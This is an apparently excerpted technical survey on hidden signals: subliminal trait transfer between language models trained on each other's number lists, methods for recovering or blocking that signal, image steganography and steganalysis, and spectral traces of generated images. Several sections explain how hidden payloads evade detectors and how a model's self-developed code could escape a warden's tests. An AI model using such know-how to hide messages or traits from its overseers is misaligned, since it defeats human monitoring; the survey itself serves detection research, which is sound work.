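Subliminal learning occurs when a language model trained on another model's outputs picks up one of its traits, although the outputs have nothing to do with that trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in 2025, mainly in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI's service for training those models further is no longer available, so later researchers have worked with smaller open models. One replication, by van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, used this procedure:

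1. Give a model, the teacher, a system prompt (a standing instruction) that it loves a certain animal.
2. Ask it 30,000 times to continue a sequence of numbers between 0 and 999 with up to ten more.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Train a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on these lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student that learned from the lists of a teacher without the prompt.

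When the teacher's prompt was about Donald Trump instead of an animal, a student based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was weaker when the teacher wrote chess moves instead of numbers. But some Qwen students named their teacher's animal less often than the control did, including those whose teachers' prompts were about elephants, dogs or tigers. The Ministral 8B model showed almost no effect.

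Average effects are much smaller. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models. Training on number lists raised the probability of the target animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, with results ranging from a drop of 0.2 points to a rise of 9.1. These measurements were averaged over all of training, which gives a lower figure than a final measurement if the preference appears late.

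Skills can spread in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters answered unrelated instructions. The student model already had a weaker form of this skill, and training on the teacher's answers raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with 95.2% for the teacher.

### Why a shared base model helps

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the common starting point of teacher and student. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, worked out the mathematics for a simple case in which the trait is a known vector Δ. Adding Δ to a copy of the model's internal activations turns it into the teacher. The student starts without such a vector and learns one by trying to predict the teacher's numbers. To a first approximation, its first training step goes in the direction

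F · Δ

where F is the Fisher information matrix (unrelated to the network F above). It measures how strongly each change in the activations affects the predicted numbers. F can distort a direction but never reverse it, because the product Δᵀ·F·Δ cannot be negative. A step that improves the student's predictions of the numbers therefore never takes it further from the trait, at least at first, even though the data contain no mention of an animal. In a model with different internals, the same vector would generally mean something else, and the argument would no longer apply.

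Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that this account fits prompted teachers fairly well. The prompt shifted the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and the student's activations shifted in a similar direction. When they removed that direction from the teacher but kept the prompt, nearly all the effect disappeared. A vector from another model family, OLMo, made predictions of Qwen's numbers worse, which may explain why traits rarely pass between different models. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) partly disagree in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. In their experiments, students imitated the teacher's steering vector when its bias came from one, but did not imitate a vector when the bias came from a prompt.

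A student model can sometimes pick up a teacher's preference even when the two don't share a base model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested pairs of small Pythia models. The student's preference exceeded that of every control student in 97% of runs when teacher and student shared a base model, and in 19% when the two had different starting weights and had read their training data in a different order. Among the runs that exceeded every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points with a shared base model and 0.8 with different ones, though one run with different models reached 61.1. The strongest transfer between different models often required such long training that it damaged the student's general language ability.

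Tang and colleagues also found that some versions of a model worked well as teachers but poorly as students, while others did the reverse. So a developer who trains one model on a suspect dataset and sees no change cannot conclude that the dataset is safe for other models.

Researchers also disagree about whether the effect depends on the training method. LoRA saves computation by leaving a model's weights unchanged and training a small add-on whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at medium ranks and vanished when they trained all the weights. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. So the effect doesn't require LoRA in every model, though it may in the larger ones that Nief and colleagues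 tested.

Nief and colleagues also trained a Qwen student on lists from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, under a system prompt that introduced the student as ChatGPT. With the same prompt at test time, 97.9% of the student's answers about favourite animals contained "wolf". With Qwen's default prompt, only 0.9% did, below the 8.9% before training. A tester who used only the default prompt would have missed the preference.

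### Attempts to find the signal in the lists

The simplest test is to have another language model read the lists and guess the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found this does not work.

Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by a biased Qwen teacher from those written by an unbiased one. Its area under the curve was 0.53, where guessing gives 0.50. Both teachers favoured the same numbers, mostly ones with consecutive digits such as 123 and 678. The researchers concluded that the two sets of lists were not meaningfully separable and that no specific number produced the preference.

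But weak evidence accumulates over a dataset. If the 0.53 isn't due to chance and the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, the two teachers' average scores differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation. That is too small to judge one list by, but over 10,000 lists it amounts to about ten standard errors, so a tester with a good reference could easily tell the two datasets apart. However, the replication gives no margin of error for the 0.53, so the difference may be due to chance.

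Tang and colleagues provide better evidence that frequencies can matter. They counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random according to those frequencies, which removed any meaningful order. In Pythia models, these lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer, so a histogram contained much of the signal. In OLMo models, they produced only 5% to 36%. They contrast this with the original work on GPT-4.1 nano, where shuffling the numbers across answers sharply reduced transfer, which suggests that most of that signal lay in how the numbers were arranged.

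A tester could compare such histograms with those of an unbiased model. A difference would show that something had changed but would not identify the change, because the shifted frequencies of 123 or 678 have no recognizable connection to owls.

Chen and colleagues looked at why the effect usually requires tens of thousands of lists. They compared students that learned from the numbers alone with students that also saw the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next token. A few hundred lists were enough to recover the teacher's vector almost exactly when the probabilities were included, while tens of thousands of lists of numbers alone still fell well short of that. A small set of lists therefore contains enough prefixes to identify the trait, but the random choice of each token obscures it. A warden who can obtain a model's probabilities may learn more from a few hundred outputs than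 from a much larger collection of plain text.

### Recovering the teacher's prompt

Hu and colleagues have come closest to reading the signal. They start from the fact that a teacher's lists are, on average, most probable under the prompt that produced them. The average surprisal of the lists under some other prompt s is

average surprisal = H + D(P_teacher ‖ P_s)

where H is the entropy of the teacher's own distribution, which does not depend on s, and D is the relative entropy between that distribution and the model's distribution under s. Searching for the prompt with the lowest average surprisal should therefore lead back to the teacher's instructions.

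The SALVE method searches in three steps. It first replaces the system prompt with 128 artificial word vectors and adjusts them until the model predicts the lists as well as possible. It then asks the model to put its system prompt into words. Finally, because the answers are unreliable, it builds the text one sentence at a time and keeps the versions that make the lists most probable.

The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs across lists from Qwen teachers with four different favourite animals. A related method found the right animal in 7 of 20 runs, and seven other search methods never did. One recovered prompt described an enthusiastic assistant with "a profound love for cats".

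The surprisal figures suggest that the lists are not well hidden from a tester who already suspects the right prompt. The average surprisal was 0.516, apparently in nats per token, under Qwen's default prompt and 0.410 under the teacher's true prompt. The difference of about 0.1 nats per token is far larger than the 0.005 nats per reply for the chatbot that says "Sure" too often. A hundred tokens would provide about 10 nats of evidence, so the tester could confirm the prompt from a few lists. Part of the difference may come from the prompt's effect on the format of the answers rather than from the animal, but it still suggests that the classifier with an area of 0.53 was a weak test.

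SALVE also recovered the trait from lists that had hardly any effect on students based on Meta's Llama models. When Hu and colleagues mixed the biased lists with clean ones, SALVE identified the animal whenever enough biased data remained to change the student. It was much less reliable when the teacher's bias came from a vector instead of a prompt, probably because a short text cannot describe every change to a model. It also needs the weights of a suitable model, so a warden cannot run it on the lists alone. Researchers had deliberately produced or selected all the datasets in these experiments to carry a trait.

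Other methods depend even more on access to the models. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026) compares the student's first training update with the change that gave the teacher its trait. In a controlled setting, this comparison predicted transfer almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.997. But four audits failed to detect a tendency to agree with the user, which passed to students at about 0.63 of its strength in the teacher.

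It may be easier to block the signal than to find it, as with CycleGAN. Rewording the prompts in the training data did not reliably work for Yanagisawa and colleagues, but they had more success with a penalty that kept the student's predictions close to the original model's early in training. It cut the average rise in the target animal's probability from 3.0 percentage points to 0.2 with number lists, and from 3.3 to 0.9 with worked solutions to maths problems. Students that learned from the solutions still improved at maths by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. The penalty does not require the developer to know the trait in advance, but existing methods such as adding the teacher's prompt to the training examples do, according to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026).

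### Why amplification works on maps but not on numbers

Contrast enhancement worked on the maps because a real map is nearly flat in places where the generated one had texture, so the residual there is mostly payload. In a list of supposedly random numbers, each number can barely be predicted from its neighbours, so there is no smooth background to remove. The closest equivalent is the change in surprisal when a tester switches prompts, and measuring it requires a language model and a good guess at the prompt.

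The payloads also differ greatly in size. A generated map held fine details of an entire photograph, whereas a preference for one of ten animals is only log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, spread over 10,000 lists. A single map therefore contains enough information to show a pattern when amplified, but no single list has to contain anything a reader could recognise.

The two signals also arose in different ways. CycleGAN's code was a shortcut that developed as the sender and receiver trained together. In subliminal learning, nothing rewards the teacher for encoding its preference in numbers, and the student does not have to exist when the teacher writes them. The signal is more like a harmless quirk that passes on the preference only when another model trains on it. A developer who checked training objectives for incentives to hide information could have predicted CycleGAN's behaviour, but would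 have found no such incentive behind the number lists.

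## Detecting messages planted in images

Experiments with planted messages produce error rates, unlike the visual comparison of CycleGAN's maps. Researchers hide a payload of known size in some images, leave others untouched, and count how often a test classifies them correctly. The tester usually knows the hiding method but not the secret key, so the task is easier than Eve's blind test.

### Tests for overwritten bits

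The simplest hiding programs overwrite the last bit of a pixel's brightness level, a method called least-significant-bit (LSB) replacement. Level 128 is 10000000 in binary and 129 is 10000001, so the last bit determines whether the level is even or odd. The program makes the level odd to hide a 1 and even to hide a 0, so it can hide one bit per pixel. About half the pixels already have the right bit and don't change.

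The easiest test is to look at the lowest bits alone, painting pixels with odd values white and those with even values black. In a drawing, or in the overexposed sky of a photograph, many neighbouring pixels have exactly the same level, so outlines of the scene remain visible in the black-and-white picture. A message written row by row replaces these outlines with speckle down to the row where the message ends. But in most photographs the lowest bits look random anyway, as Fridrich, Goljan and Du (2001) point out in *Reliable Detection of LSB Steganography in Color and Grayscale Images*, so a sender can defeat this test by choosing a slightly noisy photograph.

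Westfeld and Pfitzmann's chi-square test relies on LSB replacement moving pixels only within fixed pairs of levels. A pixel at 128 can become 129 and vice versa, but neither can become 127 or 130. If an encrypted message overwrites the LSB of every pixel, the two levels in each pair end up about equally common, whereas in an untouched photograph their frequencies usually differ.

Suppose 120 pixels have level 128 and 80 have level 129. A full message would leave about 100 at each level. The test squares the difference between each count and the expected count, divides by the expected count, and adds the results:

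χ² = (120 − 100)²/100 + (80 − 100)²/100 = 4 + 4 = 8

Random bits would produce a split at least this uneven only about 0.5% of the time, so these pixels probably don't hold a full message. A split of 104 to 96 would give a value of 0.32, which fits a full message well, so low values are suspicious. A photograph with no message can also have a few evenly split pairs, so the test adds up the values for many pairs. A hundred pairs split 120 to 80 would give a total of 800, whereas a full message would give about 100, with a standard deviation of 14.

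The test works much less well on shorter messages scattered across the image. If a message overwrites a random half of the pixels, only a quarter of all the pixels change, and the counts move from 120 and 80 to about 110 and 90. The value for this pair is then about 2, and a hundred such pairs would give a total well above 200, so the test would not flag the image. According to Fridrich and colleagues, the test is very reliable if the tester knows where the message is, for example in consecutive pixels, but it detects scattered messages only when they fill nearly all the pixels.

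### Smooth and rough groups

Fridrich and colleagues designed RS analysis to detect scattered messages. It measures the roughness of a small group of neighbouring pixels by adding up the differences between neighbours:

f = |x₂ − x₁| + |x₃ − x₂|

The tester then changes the middle pixel by one level and checks whether the group becomes rougher (a "regular" group) or smoother (a "singular" one). The change can be an ordinary flip, which swaps levels within the pairs that LSB replacement uses, such as 100 and 101. It can also be a shifted flip, which uses the pairs in between, so 100 becomes 99 and 101 becomes 102.

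If all three pixels in an untouched group are at 100, both flips make the group rougher. If a message has overwritten all three pixels, each is at 100 or 101 at random, which gives eight equally likely patterns. The ordinary flip makes two of them rougher and two smoother, and leaves the other four as rough as before. The shifted flip makes all eight rougher, because it always moves the middle pixel out of the 100–101 pair.

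In most untouched photographs, the number of regular groups is nearly the same under the ordinary flip and the shifted one, and so is the number of singular groups. As a message grows, the numbers of regular and singular groups converge under the ordinary flip and move apart under the shifted one, so the difference between the two flips' results indicates the length of the message. To calculate the length, the tester measures this difference in the suspect image, measures it again after flipping every lowest bit, and extrapolates back to the point where the two flips would give the same results.

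In one test, the researchers used three hiding programs to fill 5% of a colour photograph's capacity, which flipped about 2.5% of the lowest bits. Estimates of that share ranged from 2.41% to 2.85%. Noisy images are harder to measure accurately, and a small scanned photograph gave an estimate of about 2.5% before it contained any message.

Across 331 JPEG images with no hidden message, the estimated message length had a standard deviation of 0.5% of the number of pixels. Fridrich and colleagues concluded that this test could not detect messages below 0.005 bits per pixel in high-quality images. A message at that limit, about 600 characters of plain text in a one-megapixel photograph, would raise the estimate by one standard deviation. If the errors follow a bell curve, a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate would detect about 9% of these messages, and detecting 90% would require a payload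 of about 0.018 bits per pixel. By the square root law, the number of bits per pixel that can be hidden safely should fall as images get larger.

### Hiding without fixed pairs

A small change to the hiding method, called LSB matching, defeats both the chi-square test and RS analysis. When the program needs to change a pixel's lowest bit, it adds or subtracts 1 at random. A pixel at 128 may become 127 or 129, so the values no longer form the fixed pairs that the tests rely on. The receiver still reads the message from the lowest bits.

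In *Steganalysis of LSB Matching in Grayscale Images*, Ker calls LSB matching much harder to detect than LSB replacement. His detectors use the image's histogram, the number of pixels at each brightness level. LSB matching randomly moves some pixels up or down one level, which blurs the histogram and weakens the high frequencies in its Fourier transform. But a tester who doesn't have the original image can't tell how sharp its histogram was. Ker addressed this by using a shrunken copy of the image as a reference and by counting pairs of neighbouring pixels instead of single ones. The resulting detectors were far more reliable than earlier ones.

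Rich models extend neighbour counting to a much larger scale. For example, a filter might predict that each pixel equals the one to its left. A row with levels 100, 102, 101, 101 and 104 then has residuals, or prediction errors, of 2, −1, 0 and 3. The model caps large residuals, here at ±2, so that each can take only five values. It then counts how often each of the 5⁴ = 625 possible runs of four residuals occurs, and repeats the count for many different filters. Adding or subtracting 1 at random makes jagged runs such as 1, −1, 1, −1 more common and flat runs rarer. A classifier trained on images with and without messages learns which counts distinguish the two.

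The sender can make changes harder to detect by placing them where pixel values are already hard to predict. *Evaluating Multimodal Steganalysis for Split-Payload Audiovisual Steganography* (2026) credits a family of methods called UNIWARD with showing that changes are hardest to detect in textured or complex regions. These methods give each possible change a distortion score, high in a clear sky and low in gravel or foliage, and choose a set of changes that conveys the message with a low total score. The residuals in gravel are already large and irregular, so an extra difference of one level hardly affects the counts.

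### Neural detectors

A neural detector learns from examples which residual patterns to look for, instead of counting patterns a person has defined. Networks designed to recognise objects aren't well suited to this, because the hidden signal is much weaker than the visible scene. Steganalysis networks therefore usually begin with filters that suppress the scene and leave the fine grain. SRNet, which many researchers use as a standard detector, learns both the filtering and the final classification from examples, according to *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025).

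The ALASKA2 contest tested how well detectors could find messages hidden in varied photographs by adaptive methods. Fridrich, Butora and colleagues, who competed in it, describe the design in *Modern Steganalysis*. The organisers resized, sharpened, denoised or otherwise processed the images at random, then saved them as colour JPEGs of 512 by 512 pixels at one of three quality settings (75, 90 or 95). They hid messages with three methods, J-UNIWARD, J-MiPOD and UERD, and varied the payload between images. Entrants ranked 5,000 test images by how likely each was to contain a message, and the score was a weighted version of the area under the curve.

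Ranking suits a contest because it requires no threshold, but a warden must choose one, usually before she sees the suspect images. A high contest score therefore does not guarantee the false-positive rate she wants.

Recent experiments often involve much larger payloads, because neural networks can now hide a whole picture inside another of the same size. An uncompressed colour picture has 24 bits per pixel, nearly 5,000 times the rate that was too small for RS analysis to detect. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight detectors on seven methods that hide pictures and five that hide text. It scored the detectors with F1. Half of the test images contained no hidden data, so a detector that flagged every image would score 0.667.

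The table gives some of their results on photographs from the ALASKA2 collection. Each detector had trained on the same hiding method and kind of photograph.

| Hiding method | Payload | Rich model | SRNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiNet | Picture | 0.848 | 0.979 | 1.000 |
| DeepMIH | Picture | 0.588 | 0.447 | 0.999 |
| StegFormer | Picture | 0.589 | 0.459 | 0.996 |
| CLPSTNet | Text | 0.509 | 0.456 | 0.981 |
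| SteganoGAN | Text | 0.567 | 0.525 | 0.883 |

DeepMIH changes pixel values by only about 1.3 levels on average, which is hard to see, yet the detector SiaStegNet detected it almost perfectly. But if payloads were rare, most of the alarms from a detector with an F1 of 0.999 could be false.

The low scores for the rich model and SRNet may be due more to this experiment than to the detectors. Sun and colleagues trained on only about 5,000 ALASKA2 photographs, for half an hour at most. In *On the Possible Detectability of Image-in-Image Steganography* (2026), a rich model with a different classifier did much better, with accuracy above 99% on every picture-hiding method tested except an early one by Baluja, where it was 80%. In *StegGNN* (2026), SRNet detected that paper's own hiding method with over 95% accuracy after retraining on at least 100 pairs of images, one with a payload and one without.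 A warden who has the hiding program can make these pairs herself, so needing 100 of them is hardly the obstacle that *StegGNN* presents it as. Without the program, she may not be able to get even one pair.

Some new methods evade these detectors better. *Style as Cover* (2026) describes one that hides a picture while changing the visual style of another. SRNet detected it with 51.5% accuracy and SiaStegNet with 51.0%, where guessing gives 50%, and more training pairs hardly helped. Detectors identified most of the competing methods more than 60% of the time. A test other than these two might still succeed, since nobody has shown that the method's outputs have the same distribution as images with nothing hidden in them.

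### When the training images come from the wrong source

A detector can also fail on a hiding method it was trained to detect if the message-free images in its training set come from a different source than the images being tested. Researchers call this cover-source mismatch. *Cover-source mismatch in steganalysis* (Mallet, Beneš and Cogranne, 2024) reviews 102 papers on the subject. In one of them, switching to different cameras raised the error rate from 15% to the level of guessing.

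A payload usually changes an image's statistics much less than a change of camera or software does, so a detector trained on images from one camera can fail on images from another. If it learns to separate innocent from payload-carrying images using camera A, innocent images from camera B may differ so much that it flags all of them. If camera B's images differ in the opposite direction, the detector may miss every payload. Object recognition suffers less from such differences because a dog in a picture is a much stronger signal than a hidden message.

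A high error rate on new images doesn't always indicate a mismatch, because some sources are simply harder. Mallet and colleagues therefore use a measure called regret. If ε(X, Y) is the error rate of a detector trained on source X and tested on source Y, then

regret = ε(X, Y) − ε(Y, Y)

In their example, a detector trained on X has an error rate of 38% on Y, while one trained on Y has an error rate of 35%, so the regret is 3 percentage points. On X, a detector trained on Y has an error rate of 33%, while one trained on X has an error rate of 20%, so the regret is 13 points. Detectors may therefore transfer well from one source to another but badly in the other direction.

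The problem of mismatched training and test images became widely known in 2010, during a contest called BOSS. The organisers had made all the training images from raw camera files with the same script, but the test set also included JPEGs straight from a camera. Every competitor did much worse on those. JPEG compression is the largest known cause of mismatch, and later processing steps generally matter more than earlier ones. Strong filtering and resizing have large effects, the camera's sensitivity setting has a moderate one, and aperture and exposure time matter little. The choice of JPEG software can also contribute, as Beneš, Hofer and Böhme discuss in *The Effect of the JPEG Implementation on the Cover-Source Mismatch Error*.

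Sun and colleagues also found large losses in detection performance with neural hiding methods when they tested detectors on photographs from another collection (DIV2K or ALASKA2) and on hiding methods that were not in the training data.

| Detector | Trained on | F1 there | Tested on | F1 there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | Baluja's method, ALASKA2 | 0.99 | Same method, DIV2K | 0.03 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet, DIV2K | 0.98 | Same method, ALASKA2 | 0.03 |
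| StegNet | StegFormer | 0.98 | DeepMIH | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | 0.98 | FNNS | 0.00 |

An F1 near zero means the detector missed almost every payload, which is far worse than flagging images at random. A warden relying on it would see few alarms and might conclude that nobody was hiding anything. Most of the neural detectors did stay nearly perfect on two of the seven picture-hiding methods, PRIS and CRoSS, when only the collection of photographs changed. But when detectors trained on hidden pictures had to find hidden text, or the reverse, average F1 was between 0.10 and 0.30.

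### Remedies for mismatch

The best remedy is to train the detector on images from the suspect's own source, but a warden rarely knows that source exactly. Mallet and colleagues compared three alternatives.

- Train one detector on a wide mixture of sources. This gave the best results overall, though such a detector is usually slightly worse on each source than one trained for it alone.
- Train a separate detector for each source, and use a forensic test to choose between them. In most studies, this at most doubled the error rate of a perfectly matched detector. But nobody can cover every possible source, and the forensic test makes errors of its own.
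- Adapt an existing detector, or its training data, to the statistics of the suspect images. This helped less consistently, though some studies reported better results than with a matched detector.

The first approach may not need a very large collection, since Giboulot, Bas and colleagues found in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis* that relatively few training images could reduce the mismatch.

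If every image from a suspect AI model carries a payload, a detector that adapts to those images may learn to treat the payload as part of the normal background.

*Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) suggests that the ultimate solution may be to recognise a mismatch between the detector and the source of the images, and refuse to give a verdict. Aletheia, an open-source steganalysis toolkit, includes such a check, which Pristauz-Telsnigg describes in his master's thesis, *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*. The tester hides an additional message in each suspect image and runs the detector on both versions. If the detector suits the source, its score should rise or stay the same. If the score often falls, the tester has reason to distrust the original verdicts.

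### When the covers are generated by AI

Image generators are a new source of cover images, and detectors trained on photographs often fail on these images. Pristauz-Telsnigg tested Aletheia's neural detectors, which were trained on ALASKA2 photographs, on about 10,000 images from each of four diffusion models. He saved each image at three JPEG quality settings and hid messages with J-UNIWARD and J-MiPOD, at 0.4 bits per nonzero frequency coefficient in the JPEG file. The detectors' error rate was often close to 50%. Further training on generated images improved the results considerably, even on images from other generators. Messages were also easier to detect at lower JPEG quality.

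*Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?* reaches a similar conclusion with a wide range of generators. Senders can exploit cover-source mismatch by hiding messages in generated images, but wardens can reduce the mismatch. Detectors for distinguishing generated images from photographs have a related problem with unfamiliar sources.

For a generated image, the "camera" is the model, its version and its settings, together with any later processing. The warden can't retake a suspect's photographs, but if she can run the same generator, she can make as many innocent images as she likes. The thesis reports about six seconds per image for one setup, so 10,000 images would take around 17 hours. With a commercial model, she depends on what the provider allows and may not notice when an update changes the images' statistics. Her reference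 images will also contain the provider's watermark, which she has to leave in because a detector trained on unmarked images might mistake it for a secret message.

*GIFDL* (2025) mentions several methods that use the message to choose the random numbers from which a generator makes an image, instead of editing a finished one. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security of Diffusion-based Generative Steganography*, say that such methods based on diffusion models effectively resist traditional steganalysis. If the chosen numbers had exactly the same distribution as ordinary random ones, the hiding would be perfectly secure.

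Sun and colleagues found CRoSS, which also uses a diffusion model, to be one of the easiest methods to detect, with F1 scores close to 1 for most detectors. This may not contradict the findings above, because their images without hidden messages were photographs, while the CRoSS images were generated. A detector could have scored well just by recognising that a picture was generated. A fairer test would compare CRoSS with ordinary pictures from the same diffusion model.

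Rich models and neural detectors both need examples with and without the payload, but when a model develops its own code in training, as CycleGAN did, the tester has no program that can produce them. A detector trained on other hiding methods would probably miss the code, given how badly detectors transferred between methods. A developer could try to create the missing examples by training a second version of the model with a low-pass filter between the two networks, as Utz and colleagues did. But the two versions would also differ in other ways, so a detector trained to distinguish them might learn those differences instead of the payload.

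## Frequency traces left by image generators

Generated pictures differ statistically from photographs even when nobody has hidden anything in them. The best-understood difference comes from upsampling, the step in which a generator enlarges a small internal image, and is easiest to see in the frequency spectrum. Detectors based on such differences can be very accurate on familiar generators, but many miss nearly all images from newer ones.

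### Why upsampling leaves a trace

An image generator typically starts with a small grid of numbers and doubles its width and height several times. One common way to fill in the new pixels, transposed convolution, sets them to zero and then runs a small filter over the grid.

Take a row of two pixels with brightness 1 and 3. Its Fourier values are the sum, 1 + 3 = 4, and the difference, 1 − 3 = −2. Inserting a zero after each pixel gives the row [1, 0, 3, 0], which has four Fourier values:

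- X(0) = 1 + 3 = 4
- X(1) = 1 − 3 = −2
- X(2) = 1 + 3 = 4
- X(3) = 1 − 3 = −2

The spectrum of the short row now appears twice. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, derived the same result for rows of any length. When a row of M pixels becomes a row of 2M, pixel m moves to position 2m, so

X_up(k) = Σ x(m) · e^(−2πi·k·2m/2M) = Σ x(m) · e^(−2πi·k·m/M) = X(k)

The twos cancel, which leaves the formula for the short row. But k now runs up to 2M − 1, and X repeats after M values. (The derivation also applies to generated music, which is a one-dimensional signal.)

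In the row of four pixels, X(2) measures the fastest frequency, an alternation between light and dark. The value 4, which measured only overall brightness in the short row, is copied to X(2), and the alternation is easy to see in [1, 0, 3, 0]. In a picture, the copies appear in both directions and form a grid of bright points in the spectrum. Two successive doublings produce a pattern that repeats every four pixels, like the one Corvi and colleagues found in pictures from diffusion models.

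The filter that follows can weaken the copy. Suppose it adds half of each neighbour to every pixel, treating the row as a loop. Then [1, 0, 3, 0] becomes [1, 2, 3, 2], with Fourier values [8, −2, 0, −2], and the fastest frequency is gone. An ideal filter would keep everything below the halfway point of the spectrum, where the original lies, and remove everything above it. But a filter this short fades out gradually, multiplying the slowest frequency by 2, those halfway up by 1 and the fastest by 0. It therefore lets through part of the copy and weakens some of the genuine detail. Durall and colleagues argue that the 3-by-3 filters in most generators cannot correct such a wide band of frequencies.

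Other generators fill the new pixels by interpolation, which copies a neighbouring value or averages two of them. Averaging turns [1, 3] into [1, 2, 3, 2], so it tends to leave too little power at high frequencies. Durall and colleagues shrank real images by half and trained a small network to restore them. The restored images had a large excess of high-frequency power when the network used transposed convolution, and were blurred when it used interpolation.

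### From a spectrum to a verdict

A grid of points is easy to see in an average over many images, but a tester usually has to judge one picture. The procedure that Durall and colleagues used has four steps:

1. Convert the picture to greyscale and compute its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. Group the frequencies into rings, so that each ring contains all waves of about the same speed, whatever their direction, and combine the power in each ring into one number.
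3. Divide the results by the value at frequency zero, so that bright and dark pictures are comparable.
4. Give the resulting curve to a classifier that has seen the curves of real and generated pictures.

For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this reduces about a million Fourier values to 512 numbers. In photographs, the curve roughly follows a power law:

S(ρ) ∝ ρ^(−α)

Here S is the average power in a ring and ρ is the ring's frequency as a fraction of the highest frequency. If α is 2, doubling the frequency divides the power by four. A generator that leaves copies of its spectrum at high frequencies produces a curve that stops falling near ρ = 1.

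Averaging the power over each ring makes a broad excess easier to measure but hides narrow peaks. The outermost ring of such a picture contains about 3,200 frequencies, so a single point with 100 times the usual power raises the ring's average by only about 3%. Averaging also discards direction, although a grid has a very specific one.

### The first detectors and a way around them

Durall and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 100% on public collections of faces, using a simple classifier and little training data. Their high-resolution collection combined real and generated faces from four sources, so part of the difference between real and generated faces may have come from how each source processed its pictures. In *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (2020), Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues examined GAN images with the discrete cosine transform and found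 that detectors did better with frequencies than with pixels.

In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now* (2019), Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on one generator could recognise images from others without much adaptation, though they thought this might not last. They also pointed out that someone who needs only one convincing fake can make several and keep one that the detector misses. If a detector catches 90% of a generator's images and its errors are independent, ten attempts give a 65% chance that at least one gets through.

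Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) showed in *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* that a small design change can also remove the high-frequency excess. They changed only the last upsampling step, because earlier steps work on smaller grids that cannot contain the finest frequencies of the finished picture. They tested 39 setups with several kinds of GAN, and all those that inserted zeros in this step had the excess. Of the 24 that used interpolation instead, 22 reproduced the spectrum of real photographs reasonably well, with comparable picture quality. Interpolation therefore doesn't have to cause the blur that Durall and colleagues had seen, probably because the filters after the last step can also amplify high frequencies.

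Chandrasegaran and colleagues then tried a detector by Dzanic and colleagues, which describes the high-frequency end of each picture's curve with three numbers and had reached accuracies of up to 99.2%. When trained on pictures from the original GANs, it failed to recognise pictures from the modified ones, even with five times the usual share of the data for training.

A developer can also train a generator not to leave the trace. Durall and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective for any difference between a generator's ring curve and the average curve of 1,000 real photographs. Together with three layers of larger filters after the last upsampling step, the penalty brought the generator's spectrum close to that of real images. A developer can use the same method to defeat any test whose result can serve as a training penalty.

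### A rise at the very end of the spectrum

Recent work looks for traces that do not depend on one way of upsampling. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, found that some generators produce too much high-frequency power and others too little. But in pictures from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which produce an image piece by piece), the curve fell as expected and then turned slightly upwards near the highest frequency. They measured this rise as

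Δ = log₁₀ S(1) − min log₁₀ S(ρ)

where the minimum covers the last part of the curve. In real photographs Δ was essentially zero.

They attribute the rise to activation functions, the simple nonlinear operations that a network applies to each value between its filters. A filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies that are already there, but a nonlinear operation can create new ones. For example, squaring the wave cos(kt) gives ½ + ½ · cos(2kt), which contains a wave of twice the frequency. A generator with many layers repeats this many times, and power accumulates at the top of the spectrum.

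Li and colleagues tested this on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model. An autoencoder compresses an image and rebuilds it, and many diffusion models use one to turn their compact internal image into pixels. When real photographs passed through it, Δ was 0.14, so the power at the end of the curve was about 38% above its lowest point. With random weights instead of trained ones, Δ was 0.06. Δ fell to 0.00 when they removed the activation functions but kept the upsampling layers, so upsampling alone does not cause the rise. But removing every activation function also changes nearly everything else a network does, so the experiment doesn't prove that harmonics build up in the way the theory describes.

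A simpler measure is the slope of the whole curve. *SlopeGuard* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures for each of eight generators. The slopes of generated pictures differed from those of real ones, but the size of the difference varied by generator, and the two groups' slopes overlapped. The paper concluded that no single threshold would work for all generators, so its detector combines the slope with features from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions.

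Li and colleagues also use the spectrum only as an aid. A second network that sees the spectrum guides an ordinary image classifier during training and is then dropped. The classifier's average accuracy was 97.0% when trained with this guidance and 94.2% without it, so most of its performance does not depend on the guidance.

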